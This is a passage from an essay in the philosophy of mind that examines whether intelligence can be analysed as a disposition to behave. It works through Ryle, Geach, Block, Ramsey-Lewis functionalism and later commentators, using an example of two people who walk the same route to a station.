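# Can intelligence be analysed as a disposition to behave, or must the analysis mention the agent's awareness of what it is doing?

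## What does it mean to analyse intelligence as a disposition to behave?

A dispositional analysis of intelligence is an account of acting intelligently that mentions only what a person does and would do in various circumstances, and nothing going on inside them. It starts from cases where two people give the same answer or make the same move in a game, but one grasps why it is right and the other has hit on it by luck or learned it by heart. "Understanding" is a convenient name for this difference, but philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Defenders of a dispositional analysis say it lies in how each person would behave if things were different. Their critics reply that behaviour is at best evidence of understanding, and that a proper account has to mention the agent's awareness of what they are doing.

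The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) gave the best-known account of intelligence as a disposition to behave, first in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and at length in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was arguing against a view he traced chiefly to Descartes, that anyone can observe a person's body but only that person can inspect their mind, and that clever acts are clever because of events in the mind. Ryle objected that if this were so, nobody could ever know whether anybody else was intelligent. We could not tell a person from a robot, and the people we call idiots might have perfectly rational inner lives despite their behaviour. Yet teachers, examiners, magistrates and sergeants judge other people's intelligence every day, mostly get it right, and know how to correct their mistakes, so Ryle concluded that they must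 be relying on something they can observe.

This argument shows that our grounds for calling people intelligent are public, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in nothing further. A doctor recognises measles by the rash, but the disease itself is an infection. So Ryle also needed to explain how observable behaviour could amount to intelligence, and he based his explanation on the notion of a disposition.

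### Fragile glass and lists of if-then statements

A disposition is a property that consists in what a thing would do if certain conditions held. Fragility is the usual example. A wine glass that sits unbroken in a cupboard for forty years is fragile the whole time, because it would have shattered if anyone had struck it. Ryle's examples are brittle glass and soluble sugar. To call glass brittle is to say what is bound or likely to happen to it under a particular condition, not to report anything happening to it now, and one if-then statement is enough to spell that out.

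Ryle calls brittleness a "single-track" disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way every time. His other example is his own tendency to fill, light and draw on a pipe whenever he is not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending funerals. He warns that these simple models mislead if we stay with them too long. A hard object, for example, resists deformation, but it would also make a sharp sound if you struck it, hurt you if you ran into it, and make a rubber ball bounce off it. To spell out what we mean by calling an animal gregarious, we would need an endless series of different if-then statements. Philosophers now call such a property a multi-track disposition, though in these passages Ryle says only that it is "not single-track".

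Like "hard" and "gregarious", most words for people's minds and characters name dispositions that show themselves in many different ways. Ryle observes that Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in a great many situations to convey her particular pride, because it was not a tendency to perform one type of action in one type of situation. Belief works the same way. A skater may insist, aloud or to himself, that the ice will bear, but he has doubts if he stays close to the bank, won't let his children skate out to the middle and keeps an eye on the life-belts.

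On a dispositional analysis of intelligence, to say that someone understands what she is doing in some line of activity is to say that if she is in situation S1, she does R1; if she is in S2, she does R2; and so on. The situations can be completely unlike each other, and so can the responses. Most of these conditionals will never be tested, just as most fragile glasses are never hit with a hammer, but they are still true or false. The words "and so on" are an open-ended clause that stands for the remaining conditionals, which nobody could list in full.

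The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains how Ryle treats the sentence "John knows French" as an "inference ticket". It entitles us to expect that John follows what he reads in *Le Monde* and makes himself understood on the telephone to Paris. We don't withdraw the claim if he fails to reply sensibly when asleep, drunk or in a panic, or if he mistranslates a highly technical treatise, because we only expect him to cope fairly well with most ordinary tasks that use French. Each expectation therefore includes an unstated "ordinarily". This vagueness is part of the ordinary notion of knowing French, which is useful despite it.

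Glass breaks because of its molecular structure, but Ryle denies that the disposition word "fragile" must refer to that structure. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, offers a comparison that makes this denial easier to accept. A bank balance amounts to a great many dispositions of the bank, such as the disposition to push currency out of its machines at your command. Dennett calls it "an indefinitely large system of interlocked if-thens". Some mechanism keeps track of all this, and technicians care how it does so. But a bank statement is not about the mechanism, and a financial genius can be quite ignorant of it.

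Ryle went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we often know that a wire conducts electricity or that a man knows French without having found anything hidden, and that finding something hidden would only entitle us to predictions and explanations we already give. That seems too strong, at least for wires and glass. Someone who knows the structure of a glass can explain why it breaks, and can predict how a newly invented kind will behave before anyone has dropped a piece. But the more modest claim still holds. People could truly say that glass was fragile long before they knew anything about molecules, so "fragile" can hardly *mean* anything about molecules. A large part of the critics' dispute is over whether "understands" is like "fragile" in this respect.

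On the usual reading of Ryle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the responses are whole actions, such as scoring a goal or paying a debt, rather than mere muscle movements. His own lists also include silent activities such as imagining, drawing a conclusion and working out a sum in one's head. A strict dispositional analysis has to leave those out or explain each of them by further statements about behaviour. It is therefore tidier than anything in Ryle, and scholars dispute whether he meant to define anything by such lists at all. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Ullin Place (1999) counted the treatment of dispositional statements as if-then statements among Ryle's achievements, but he counted the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, from which Ryle's account of intelligence develops, among the failures.

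### Grading people and describing what they do

Psychologists mostly use "intelligence" for a trait that people have more or less of and that intelligence tests try to measure. But we also say that someone drove, answered a question or handled a difficult customer intelligently, which describes how they did that particular thing. The dispositional analysis concerns this second use. It analyses what it is to act with understanding, so it would be a mistake to judge it as a theory of why some people do better than others on tests.

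A person's general intelligence doesn't determine whether he is doing a particular task intelligently. Ryle imagines two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote with his mind on cricket, the other thinking what he is doing. Even if the first boy is the cleverest in the school, he is not working out this sum, whereas a dull classmate is working it out if he carries each figure and sees why he must carry it.

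Ranking people by intelligence may not require a definition of it. The psychologist Quinn McNemar (1964) pointed out that tests of general intelligence based on different definitions correlate with one another about as highly as their reliabilities allow. (A test's reliability is roughly its consistency, which limits how closely it can agree with any other test.) He concluded that the tests all measure the same thing, whatever their makers claim, and that definitions can confuse more than they enlighten. This is a fair point about ranking people, but it doesn't help us understand intelligence, because a test score adds up right answers and the difficulty is about what lies behind a single right answer.

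McNemar's immediate target was the British psychologist T. R. Miles, who in 1957 had re-examined how to define intelligence. In McNemar's mocking account, Miles struggled with the fact that the word "definition" itself has twelve definitions. McNemar suggested handing the matter to the newly formed Division of Philosophical Psychology, or perhaps forgetting about it.

People who define intelligence are often doing different things. Michael Hand (2007), in *The concept of intelligence*, separates the ordinary sense of the word, which we learn as children, from the technical senses that psychologists introduce for their own purposes. In 1923, Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests test. Hand argues that this cannot describe ordinary usage, because it would make it incoherent to suggest that IQ tests fail to measure intelligence, and people often suggest this and make sense.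 This objection doesn't apply if the definition only stipulates how a psychologist intends to use the word.

A dispositional analysis, as meant here, tries to say what acting with understanding, as we ordinarily recognise it, consists in, rather than stipulating a definition. Someone who met every condition on the list but plainly understood nothing would therefore refute it. So would someone who plainly understood but failed to meet the conditions for some reason other than drink, panic or a broken leg.

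### Ryle's positive account

Ryle holds that a person who acts intelligently does one thing in a certain manner. In his 1945 address he compares this to dancing gracefully, which involves no motions beyond the dance, and to a tidy room, which contains no extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy. He says most people who think about clever action suppose instead that it involves two acts, an outward one and an inner act of considering what to do. He calls this view the intellectualist legend, and his most famous argument against it is that it leads to an infinite regress.

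The manner of an act depends on the abilities and tendencies the agent exercises in it, not on how it looks or sounds. A parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone has stated premises from which it follows. A clown trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but Ryle's clown does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, at the right moment, where the children can see him and so as not to hurt himself. To see his fall as skilful, we look to the abilities and tendencies he is exercising in it, not to a hidden mental act behind it. Ryle had said in 1945 that when we call a particular action clever or wise, we credit the agent with the appropriate "dispositional excellence".

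Getting things right is not enough for intelligence. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks without a fault, but we call neither of them intelligent. Ryle requires that a person *apply* standards as well as meet them. By this he means that a skilful person is ready to detect and correct lapses, to repeat and improve on successes, and to profit from the example of others. These fit the if-then form well: if she slips, she corrects the mistake; if a new trick works, she keeps it; if she sees a neighbour do the job better, she copies him.

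Ryle separates an intelligent capacity from a habit in the same way. An adult walks along a pavement without minding his steps, but a mountaineer crossing ice-covered rocks in a high wind in the dark does mind his. The mountaineer is prepared for emergencies, saves effort, tries things out, and tends not to make the same mistake twice. Each exercise of a habit is a copy of the ones before it, whereas in an intelligent practice, Ryle writes, "one performance is modified by its predecessors", and the agent is still learning.

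The contrast also applies to teaching. Instructors build habits by drill, which is imposed repetition. A recruit repeats the motions of sloping arms until he can do it in his sleep, which nobody expects of map-reading. Instructors build intelligent capacities by training, which may include plenty of drill but also uses criticism and example to exercise the pupil's own judgment. In the 1945 version, Ryle compares the recruit with a circus seal, since both can learn complicated tricks by drill. But once the recruit goes on to shooting and map-reading, he begins to judge how well he is doing. He can spot a mistake, correct it or avoid it next time, and go on to teach himself.

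Ryle's most fully worked example is the marksman. A soldier hits the bull's eye, and we can't tell from that shot alone whether it was luck or skill. If he has the skill, Ryle says, he can do it again, or come close, in a stronger wind, at a different distance or with a moving target. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer to the centre. He generally checks his breathing before he pulls the trigger, and he can tell the man beside him what allowance to make for wind and refraction. A modest and varied collection of these signs usually settles the question beyond reasonable doubt, though no single one is decisive.

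The same list can be used to show that someone lacks understanding. In Ryle's example, a drunk chess player makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The onlookers attribute the move to luck because most of his moves when drunk break the rules or have no bearing on the game, he probably would not repeat the move if the same position came up again, he would not applaud it in another player, and he could not explain it or even describe the threat to his king. Ryle comments that the onlookers have to settle whether certain "could" and "would" statements are true, and need not wonder about ghostly processes in the player's head.

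Ryle counts the ability to explain oneself among the signs of intelligence, but he does not require it. A boy may pick up chess by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own his opponents reject, without ever hearing or reading a rule. We say that he knows how to play if he makes the permitted moves, avoids the forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. A boy who can recite all the rules but cannot make the moves does not know how to play. So one natural test of awareness, asking people what they are doing and why, gives Ryle only one clue among many to whether they are acting intelligently.

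Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that for Ryle habit and skill differ in category, or form, which would mean that no amount of habit adds up to a skill. Huffermann (2024), in *Correcting Ryle's Mistake*, draws on research into motor control and thinks Ryle was partly wrong to rank habits below intelligent behaviour. The readinesses alone don't obviously establish a difference in form, because a sergeant could also drill corrections, such as aiming a little to the right if the shot goes left. Ryle's best reply is probably that the sergeant can drill only the corrections he has thought of, while the trained man will also deal with faults that nobody rehearsed. That is a good reply, but it makes the difference between drill and training depend on readinesses that nobody has listed.

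Ryle's descriptions also pose a problem for the analysis, because they are full of phrases that sound like mentions of awareness. The mountaineer "thinks what he is doing", and the good shot fired "with care" and with "thought of his instructions". A strict dispositional analysis has to treat each phrase as shorthand for further dispositions, so that to say the mountaineer thinks what he is doing is just to say that he would stop if the ice creaked, would test a doubtful hold, and so on. A critic will reply that he would do these things *because* he is aware of what he is doing. Ryle has shown that this awareness need not be a separate act that comes before the climbing, but it doesn't follow that it is only a readiness to stop and test.

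### Is acting intelligently just being competent?

In the philosophy of education, Hand raises a different objection to Ryle's account. He reads Ryle as saying that to act intelligently is to act competently, and argues that competence is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. It is not sufficient because we would also need to know how the person acquired it. Someone who learns a skill quickly and with little instruction shows intelligence, while someone who needs an abnormally long course of lessons to reach the same standard does not. Nor is competence necessary, since a child's first struggles with calculus may show extraordinary intelligence well before she understands it. Hand adds that if lacking a competence made a person stupid, every novice would be stupid. He also notes that we can always ask what a competent person is competent *at*, but it is odd to ask what an intelligent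 person is intelligent at.

Hand himself proposes that intelligence is an aptitude for activities that involve a lot of theorising, where an aptitude is a matter of how easily one learns. He defends this view against two philosophers whom he takes to be following Ryle. Christopher Winch argued in 1990 that there is no single property of intelligence, only intelligence in particular activities, such as that of an intelligent footballer. Hand replies that an intelligent footballer is either an intelligent person who plays football or someone who brings a general quality of mind to his football, and that neither is the same as a competent footballer. John White, in 2002, distinguished an innate capacity to acquire abilities, a specific learned capacity, and the successful use of that capacity on an occasion. Hand objects that this leaves no way to say that Dawn is an intelligent person and Tim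 is not, since everyone has the innate capacity.

John Gingell (2007), in a reply also titled *The concept of intelligence*, objects that Ryle never analysed intelligence as competence, and that as far as he knows neither did Winch or White. He seems to be right about Ryle, who uses the clock and the seal to show that flawless performance is not enough. Hand's child with her calculus is not much of a counterexample either, since she is correcting her lapses and learning from example, which is what Ryle was asking for. The defence works less well for Winch. According to Hand, he counted performances as intelligent when they were "highly apt" or "particularly well-executed", which is at least close to competence.

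Gingell objects to Hand's own proposal on the grounds that people can theorise stupidly, so theorising cannot be what intelligence is. He also thinks some intelligent practices have no theory worth the name. His example is a friend, already an able conversationalist, who sent away for a newspaper course on improving his conversation. It advised him to become an expert on some topic and bring it up at every opportunity, which would drive listeners away. These objections don't quite refute Hand, who was talking about an aptitude for theorising and never said that every intelligent act applies a theory. But they suggest that his analysis covers only one use of the word. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, asks whether educators should abandon the concept altogether.

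Even if Hand is entirely right about what we mean when we call a person intelligent, that would not affect the analysis of acting with understanding. An aptitude is itself a disposition. To say that Dawn has one is to say how quickly she would learn if someone taught her, so Hand has replaced one set of if-then statements with another. Hand also agrees with Ryle about the clown, and about a chef chopping in his kitchen. He says they are thinking about what they are doing without theorising about it, and that this thinking consists in attending to the task, controlling their movements, monitoring how it is going and being ready for problems. This is very nearly Ryle's account of intelligent practice in different words.

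### Ann and Ben

Ryle came close to the central difficulty himself at the end of the 1945 address. He imagines that he once found out the distance from Oxford to Henley and put it in a list of road distances, which he can still recite on demand. But when someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. When he sees on a map that Banbury is about as far from Oxford as Henley is, he cannot say how far that is, or object when someone gives him a false estimate. Ryle thinks we would say that he no longer knows the distance, or that he has stored it where he cannot get at it. He has the "museum-possession" of the fact but lacks the "workshop-possession".

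Suppose Ann is walking to the station to catch a train. Roadworks have closed Mill Lane, so she cuts through the churchyard. She finds its far gate locked, so she doubles back and crosses the canal by the footbridge. Ben sets out from the same door on the same morning, makes the same turns and reaches the platform when she does. He does not know the town. He is following a sheet that somebody gave him and that he has memorised, with lines of the form "if blocked here, go there". Each line is a learned routine, a fixed response to one kind of situation that is independent of his other responses. If you struck out the line about the churchyard, the line about the footbridge would be unchanged.

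On the face of it, Ann understands what she is doing when she turns towards the footbridge, while Ben merely does the right thing. Ben may still be the more intelligent person, since remembering the sheet takes a good memory, but whether he is doesn't matter here.

So far the dispositional analysis works, and we can apply it as Ryle did to the marksman and the drunkard, by asking what each person would do if things were different. If a burst water main closed a street that is not on the sheet, Ann would find a way round and Ben would stop. If a misprint on the sheet sent Ben away from the station, he would follow it. If the railway had cancelled all the trains, Ann would turn round and look for a bus. If a stranger asked her for the quickest way to the station from the other side of town, she could probably tell him. Although Ann and Ben made the same turns this morning, their dispositions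 are very different, and a defender of the analysis can say that this difference is all we mean when we say that Ann understands and Ben does not.

But anyone can make the sheet longer by adding a line for the burst water main, correcting the misprint, and covering the buses and the stranger's question. Each line Ben learns removes one situation in which he and Ann would act differently. The sheet is also awkwardly similar to the analysis itself, since both consist of statements that begin with "if" and say what happens next. The statements describe Ann, who knows her way about, whereas Ben has simply learned them. If he learned enough of them to turn wherever Ann would turn, what, if anything, would distinguish the two of them beyond what they would do?

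## Can a list of if-then statements that ends in "and so on" define intelligence?

Ben's sheet has a last line, while the list that describes Ann ends in "and so on". A defender of the dispositional analysis can therefore say that Ann has all the dispositions on an unlimited list, and Ben has only the ones he has learned. This is a good answer if "and so on" specifies the remaining items. Otherwise, the defender has left out the only part of the list that distinguishes Ann from Ben.

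Even an infinite list can end in "and so on" without harm if we could say what belongs in it. In "2, 4, 6, 8, and so on", anyone can replace the last three words with the rule "add two". Sugar would dissolve in a cup of water, a bucket of water, a warm pond, and so on, and these endless situations share a physical feature, enough water. So the analysis needs a rule for continuing Ann's list, and the rule must not use "intelligent", "understands" or any other word of the sort the analysis is supposed to explain.

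### Three ways to finish Ann's list

We could delete "and so on", stop at a thousand items, and say that anyone with these thousand dispositions understands how to get to the station. Suppose item 612 says that if a swan blocks the towpath, the person goes round by the lock. Ann has never noticed the lock, so she would wait for the swan to move. She fails item 612, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand what she is doing. Ben, however, could learn all thousand items by heart and meet the definition without understanding them. Requiring only most of the items would let Ann meet the definition, but it would also give Ben less to memorise.

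We could instead end the list with "and other responses of the same kind, in other situations of the same kind", but then we would have to specify the kind. Ann's situations include a row of traffic cones, a locked gate, a notice on a screen and a stranger's question. Her responses include turning left, turning round, standing still to read a timetable, and talking. The situations are not physically alike, and neither are the responses. Physical likeness can also mislead us, because on the day the railway cancels every train, walking briskly to the platform is the same movement as on any other day but is pointless.

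In a passage reproduced in course notes from the University of the West Indies, Ryle asks how much efficiency there is in British Railways. We can compare train punctuality, accident rates and the legibility of timetables with last year's, but these comparisons don't add up to an amount of a single stuff called efficiency. Ryle was objecting to measuring a person's intelligence as if it were water in a reservoir. But punctual trains and legible timetables both count towards efficiency, presumably because each helps the railway serve its purpose.

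We can't define intelligence by saying that the responses are all what an intelligent person would do. This is always true, but it assumes we already know what an intelligent person would do, which is what we were trying to find out. Ryle's own wording has this problem. He describes learning as "becoming capable of doing some correct or suitable thing" in situations of certain general sorts, and "correct or suitable" identifies which responses count in a way that no description of movements could.

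The remaining option is to say that Ann does whatever serves her aim, which this morning is to catch the train. This continues the list properly, since it covers the burst water main and the misprint on the sheet. It is also less blatantly circular, because a footbridge can serve the aim of getting to the station whether or not anybody is intelligent. But the analysis now mentions something besides situations and movements, and "whatever serves her aim" is too broad. An unlocked door in the churchyard wall might get Ann to the platform in a minute, but if she has no idea it is there, we don't expect her to use it. We expect her to do what she *believes* will serve her aim.

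The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual case against behaviourist analyses in similar terms: a slight change in circumstances can defeat any proposed translation of a mental word, and a full statement of such circumstances may have to mention the agent's mind. This may not yet worry a defender, because having an aim (as a homing missile does, in something like the same sense) is not the same as being aware of anything. Whether Ann must also see her situations as bearing on her aim is a separate question. Perhaps having an aim and having a belief are themselves just dispositions.

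### The gardener who expects rain

In 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both published an objection to this suggestion. They argued that what a desire disposes a person to do depends on what else he believes and wants. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), calls this probably the most influential argument against behaviourism, and illustrates it with ice cream. Wanting an ice cream cone can't just be a disposition to grasp one when somebody holds it out, because a person who wants one won't grasp it if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, or if he would rather avoid having to return the favour.

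Geach was objecting to Ryle's claim that if a gardener thinks rain is coming, he won't bother to fetch the watering can, will have a coat within reach and will plant out extra seedlings, "and so on". In a passage Place quotes, Geach replies that Ryle has assumed, without saying so, what the gardener wants. A discontented servant who hoped to see the garden ruined would expect the same rain and do none of this. Geach's other example is Dr Johnson, who once performed a penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Johnson may have seen that rain was on its way and waited there for it without a hat. Nobody who didn't know that Johnson wished to do penance could recognise this as the behaviour of a man who expects rain.

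Defining belief and desire as dispositions to act is circular, because each definition uses the other term. To believe that the footbridge is open is to be disposed to act in ways that will get you what you want if the footbridge is open. To want to catch the train is to be disposed to act in ways that will get you onto it if your beliefs are true.

This circle differs from the one in the open-ended clause, and solving one problem need not solve the other. The open-ended clause is a problem because many responses seem to have nothing in common except that they are intelligent. Chisholm and Geach's difficulty arises with a single response, such as Ann turning towards the footbridge, because no one mental state determines whether she will do so.

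Place thinks that Ryle can accept Chisholm and Geach's point. By Ohm's law, the current in a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so nobody can predict the current from either one alone. Twelve volts across four ohms gives three amps, and so does six volts across two ohms. Likewise, Ann might turn towards the footbridge because she wants to catch the train and believes the bridge leads to the station, or because she wants to miss the train and believes the bridge leads away from the station. Physicists don't conclude from Ohm's law that resistance is unreal or more than a disposition.

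The comparison is fair up to a point, since two dispositions can be legitimate even though they show themselves only in combination. But an electrician can hold the voltage steady and change the wire, and can describe both operations without mentioning current. The obvious way to hold Ann's wants steady and change her beliefs is to tell her that the footbridge is shut and see where she goes. This works only if she hears us, understands the sentence and doesn't think we are lying, so we have relied on several other mental states to identify one. The comparison therefore shows that the dependence is harmless in physics, but it doesn't provide the definitions.

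Block himself thinks that the objection does less damage to an analysis of intelligence than to an analysis of pain or desire. Someone can groan because they are in pain, or because they have an overwhelming wish to seem to be in pain when they are not. But something that merely wished to seem intelligent would need intelligence to keep up a thorough, dependable pretence. The objection therefore leaves open that anything with the disposition to act intelligently must be intelligent. An intelligent creature might still lack the disposition, for example because it thought that acting intelligently was against its interests. Block suggests that a behaviourist can deal with this case by speaking of a capacity to act intelligently instead of a disposition.

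This is a good defence of the claim that dispositions to act intelligently guarantee intelligence. It helps less with *defining* intelligence, because we couldn't spell out "disposition to act intelligently". Also, on Block's account of capacities, each if-clause in the list mentions an internal state as well as a situation. In human beings those states include beliefs and desires, so for Ann at least, the list still contains mental words.

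### Defining belief and desire together

If belief and desire each need the other, we might define both at once. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, described the necessary device in 1929 while discussing scientific theories. The American philosopher David Lewis turned it into a general method of definition in 1970 and applied it to mental words in 1972. It begins with everything we ordinarily take for granted about how mental states arise and what they lead to. A miniature version for Ann might have three clauses:

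- When people cross the footbridge in front of her, this puts Ann in state B.
- When her sister telephones and asks her to come by the next train, this puts Ann in state D.
- B and D together cause Ann to walk to the footbridge, and neither causes it alone.

Call the whole of this T(B, D). As it stands, "B" is short for believing that the footbridge is open, and "D" for wanting to catch the train. Now replace the two names with variables, and say only that there are some states that fit:

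∃x ∃y T(x, y)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the little theory. It says that there are two states, one that the sight of people on the bridge brings about and one that the telephone call brings about, which jointly send Ann to the footbridge. The definitions follow from it:

- Ann believes that the footbridge is open = ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and Ann is in x).
- Ann wants to catch the train = ∃x ∃y (T(x, y) and Ann is in y).

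Lewis also required that only one set of states fit the description, and a serious version would need far more clauses and variables, and would have to replace "telephones and asks" with sounds reaching Ann's ear. But the definitions are no longer circular, because neither "believes" nor "wants" occurs on the right-hand side of either one. Lewis compared the method to a detective's reconstruction of a murder by three conspirators, X, Y and Z. We learn what X did partly by learning what Y and Z did, but this isn't circular, because the story as a whole is tied to the body and the bloodstains.

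But the definitions are no longer purely behavioural, because they say that Ann has inner states, which certain things cause and which cause her to do other things. This is functionalism, which Block describes as the view that we can define mental states by their causal roles. It differs from a dispositional analysis. If Ben has learned only the rule "if the telephone rings with that request while people are crossing the footbridge, walk to the footbridge", he will walk in exactly the same circumstances as Ann. Every if-then statement of this small theory about when Ann walks is therefore also true of Ben. But following the rule doesn't require one state that the call produces and another that the sight of the bridge produces, so the functional definitions can be true of Ann but not of Ben.

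A full theory of this sort would also help with the open-ended clause, because it would contain a general law instead of a list of Ann's detours. The law is roughly that someone who wants an end and believes that a certain step will achieve it takes that step, other things being equal. It covers the churchyard, the burst water main and obstacles nobody has thought of, so it replaces "and so on" just as "add two" does. A behaviourist couldn't use the law by itself, since it mentions wanting and believing, but the joint definition eliminates those words. The theory still needs a good deal of work on "other things being equal", which has to cover drink, panic and much else that nobody has listed. It also needs a systematic way of describing what each belief is about, because nobody could give a separate variable to every belief Ann might have about the streets of her town.

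Ryle would not have accepted this repair. In a passage that Block quotes, he wrote that to possess a dispositional property "is not to be in a particular state". Geach found this attitude unscientific. He wrote that a physicist would merely be impatient with someone who saw no need to look for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, because we can just say that certain if-then statements are true of one and not the other. Ira Altman (1998), in a paper also called *The Concept of Intelligence*, replies that Geach almost certainly misrepresented Ryle, who could accept that a physical process explains why the if-then statements are true. Altman seems to me right about magnets, since Ryle was talking about what disposition words mean. But a functional definition of "believes" requires only that there is some state with a certain role, and doesn't mention molecules or neurons.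 Anyone who rejects even that has to break the Chisholm-Geach circle in some other way.

Block suggests that a functionalist could define intelligence as the second-order property of having beliefs, desires and so forth that change in the right ways in response to one another and to the senses. He adds that a behaviourist should find this unsatisfactory even if it is correct, because dispositions as Ryle conceives them don't straightforwardly cause anything. The functionalist would also still have to specify what "the right ways" are.

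### Did Ryle mean to define anything?

A shorter reply to both circles is that they are a problem only for someone offering a definition. The philosopher Julia Tanney, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle, denies that he offered one. On her reading, he was reminding us how we settle disputes about whether someone is vain, believes something, or knows French, in order to argue against a theory on which nobody could ever settle them. For that purpose, we only have to be able to settle a large number of cases, so Ryle didn't need a translation that works in all of them.

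Much in the text supports her. Ryle's lists include silent activities such as imagining, which someone trying to get rid of mental words would have left out. *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) adds that Ryle called intelligence "indefinitely heterogeneous", which doesn't fit with reducing it to a definite series of if-then statements, and that he treated some mental statements as partly about dispositions and partly about events. He called these "mongrel categoricals". To say that a bird is migrating, for instance, is to report that it is flying south now and to say something about what such birds tend to do.

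Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, similarly defend Ryle against Jason Stanley, who read him as identifying each mental capacity with a long, complicated disjunction of purely physical dispositions. They think Ryle was describing the category skills belong to by showing which questions make sense about them. For example, it makes sense to ask a clown how he learned to trip like that, even if he answers that he could do it the first time he tried. He would still be a skilful clown, so his case doesn't refute the claim that skills are learned, understood as a claim about which questions make sense. Bäckström and Gustafsson acknowledge that this kind of account is circular, since we can't explain the relevant sense of "learning", as opposed to drill, without mentioning skill, judgement and intelligence. They think the circularity is harmless because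 these concepts depend on one another and none is more basic than the others.

Place, who contributed to this literature, reads Ryle differently. He calls Ryle a behaviourist of a British variety, whose doctrine was about language. On this doctrine, we use psychological words mainly to talk about what other people publicly say and do. Ryle predicted that readers would "undoubtedly, and harmlessly" stigmatise his book as behaviourist. So far Tanney and Place could both be right, since words for talking about behaviour need not be translatable into descriptions of behaviour. But Place also credits Ryle with the view that we can replace any statement ascribing a disposition with an if-then statement, without loss of meaning. This is plausible for the brittleness of glass, but I can't find such a replacement for intelligence anywhere in Ryle. The descriptions he gives instead mention imagining,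 judging and getting things right. Tanney's reading is better on this point, and Ryle was not a reductive behaviourist about intelligence.

So the circularity objection doesn't refute Ryle. But this defence has a drawback, because it leaves the circle in place. If we say that Ann exercises her own judgement and is trying to get things right, while Ben is repeating his lessons, we describe the difference between them correctly, but we already credit Ann with understanding. A critic who thinks that any adequate account must mention the agent's grasp of what she is doing could say that this one does.

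Owens (2014) defends a more recent dispositional view that also gives up one-by-one definitions. On this view, our everyday mental vocabulary describes a person's dispositions as a whole, not separate inner states with causal roles, so there is no need to say what one belief does on its own. But Owens includes dispositions to have experiences and to think, as well as to behave, so this too is no longer an analysis in terms of behaviour alone.

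### Closing the list by the manner of acting

Altman, who is broadly sympathetic to Ryle, believes that the list can be finite. Ryle had noticed that a baker bakes but a grocer doesn't "groce", because a grocer does many different things, and that there is no single verb for what intelligent people do either. He inferred that "intelligent" is a highly generic word. Altman says that this confuses two ideas. A concept may be *polymorphous*, covering many unlike kinds of action, or *determinable*, which Altman takes to mean that nobody has ever listed the actions it covers or is likely to. Chess pieces move in different ways, yet a beginner's book can list all their moves. So Ryle has shown that intelligence takes many forms, but not that the list of forms is endless.

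Altman focuses on the adverb "intelligently". People can cook, argue, drive or garden intelligently, and although the list of verbs is endless, the adverb may describe only a few ways of acting. The UWI notes compare it to "quickly", which means something like "in much less time than is normal for that activity". That meaning stays the same across activities, even though a quick marathon takes much longer than a slow 1,000 metres. If we can find a similar formula for "intelligently", we won't need "and so on".

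Altman offers two lists. According to the first, which he draws from John Holloway's 1951 work, an act is intelligent if it is not due to chance, reflex, tropism (an automatic turning towards or away from something, like a plant's towards light), habit or instinct. The second gives positive marks of intelligence: self-correcting flexibility, inventive flexibility, having many different routines, transferring a routine to a new situation, and a sudden change in the learning curve, which Altman explains as probable success.

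Holloway's contrasts don't distinguish intelligent acts from stupid ones. The UWI notes, following the philosopher of education John Kleinig, distinguish the non-intelligent, such as a flatworm, from the unintelligent, such as a person doing something stupid. A man who thinks hard about his route and deliberately chooses an idiotic one hasn't acted from chance, reflex, habit or instinct, so the contrasts show only that he is capable of acting intelligently or stupidly.

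The positive marks have the opposite fault. Altman's formula joins them with "or", so any one of them is enough. Ben's enormous sheet gives him plenty of routines, so by this formula he acts intelligently. Altman does say that criteria of this sort are looser than strict definitions, which may excuse the formula. But then the marks are good evidence of intelligence, and we still don't have an account of what intelligence is.

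Even if we require all the marks together, Ben might find a churchyard in a strange town and apply the line about the churchyard from home, which would be a silly transfer of an acquired routine. A drunkard wandering the streets is also extremely flexible. To exclude these cases, we have to say that the transfer must be apt, and that the flexible person varies her route in ways that still get her to her destination. We could judge "quickly" with only a clock and a normal time, but we can't judge "flexibly" in this sense without knowing the destination. Altman more or less concedes this when he says that all his criteria operate in "a means to ends context", which intelligence shares with habits, tropisms and instincts. So he closes his list by the option we met earlier, letting the agent's aim determine which responses belong. That avoids the blatant circle, but the aim itself still needs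 explaining.

The UWI notes prefer a formula from a writer named Schwartz, that intelligent activity shows an effective and efficient use of skills and a flexible plan of action. This seems to describe Ann very well, but it also implies that she has a *plan*, which is more than a manner of walking. The notes describe a similar difficulty in the psychologist Robert Sternberg's advice on learning from a text, which begins by telling pupils to separate relevant information from irrelevant. To follow this instruction intelligently, pupils must already know which is which.

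### Learning the kind from examples

Perhaps we don't need a rule. Children learn what a game is by being shown some games, and then recognise new ones, though hardly anyone can say what games have in common. Ryle thought that learning generally goes beyond the examples in this way. In a passage that Bäckström and Gustafsson quote, he says that a child who can only recite his multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them. The child must also be able to answer any problem within their range, and say how many toes there are in a room with six people. Similarly, a reader who has read about Ann going through the churchyard and over the footbridge knows roughly what she would do about a fallen tree, so "and so on" is evidently informative to that reader.

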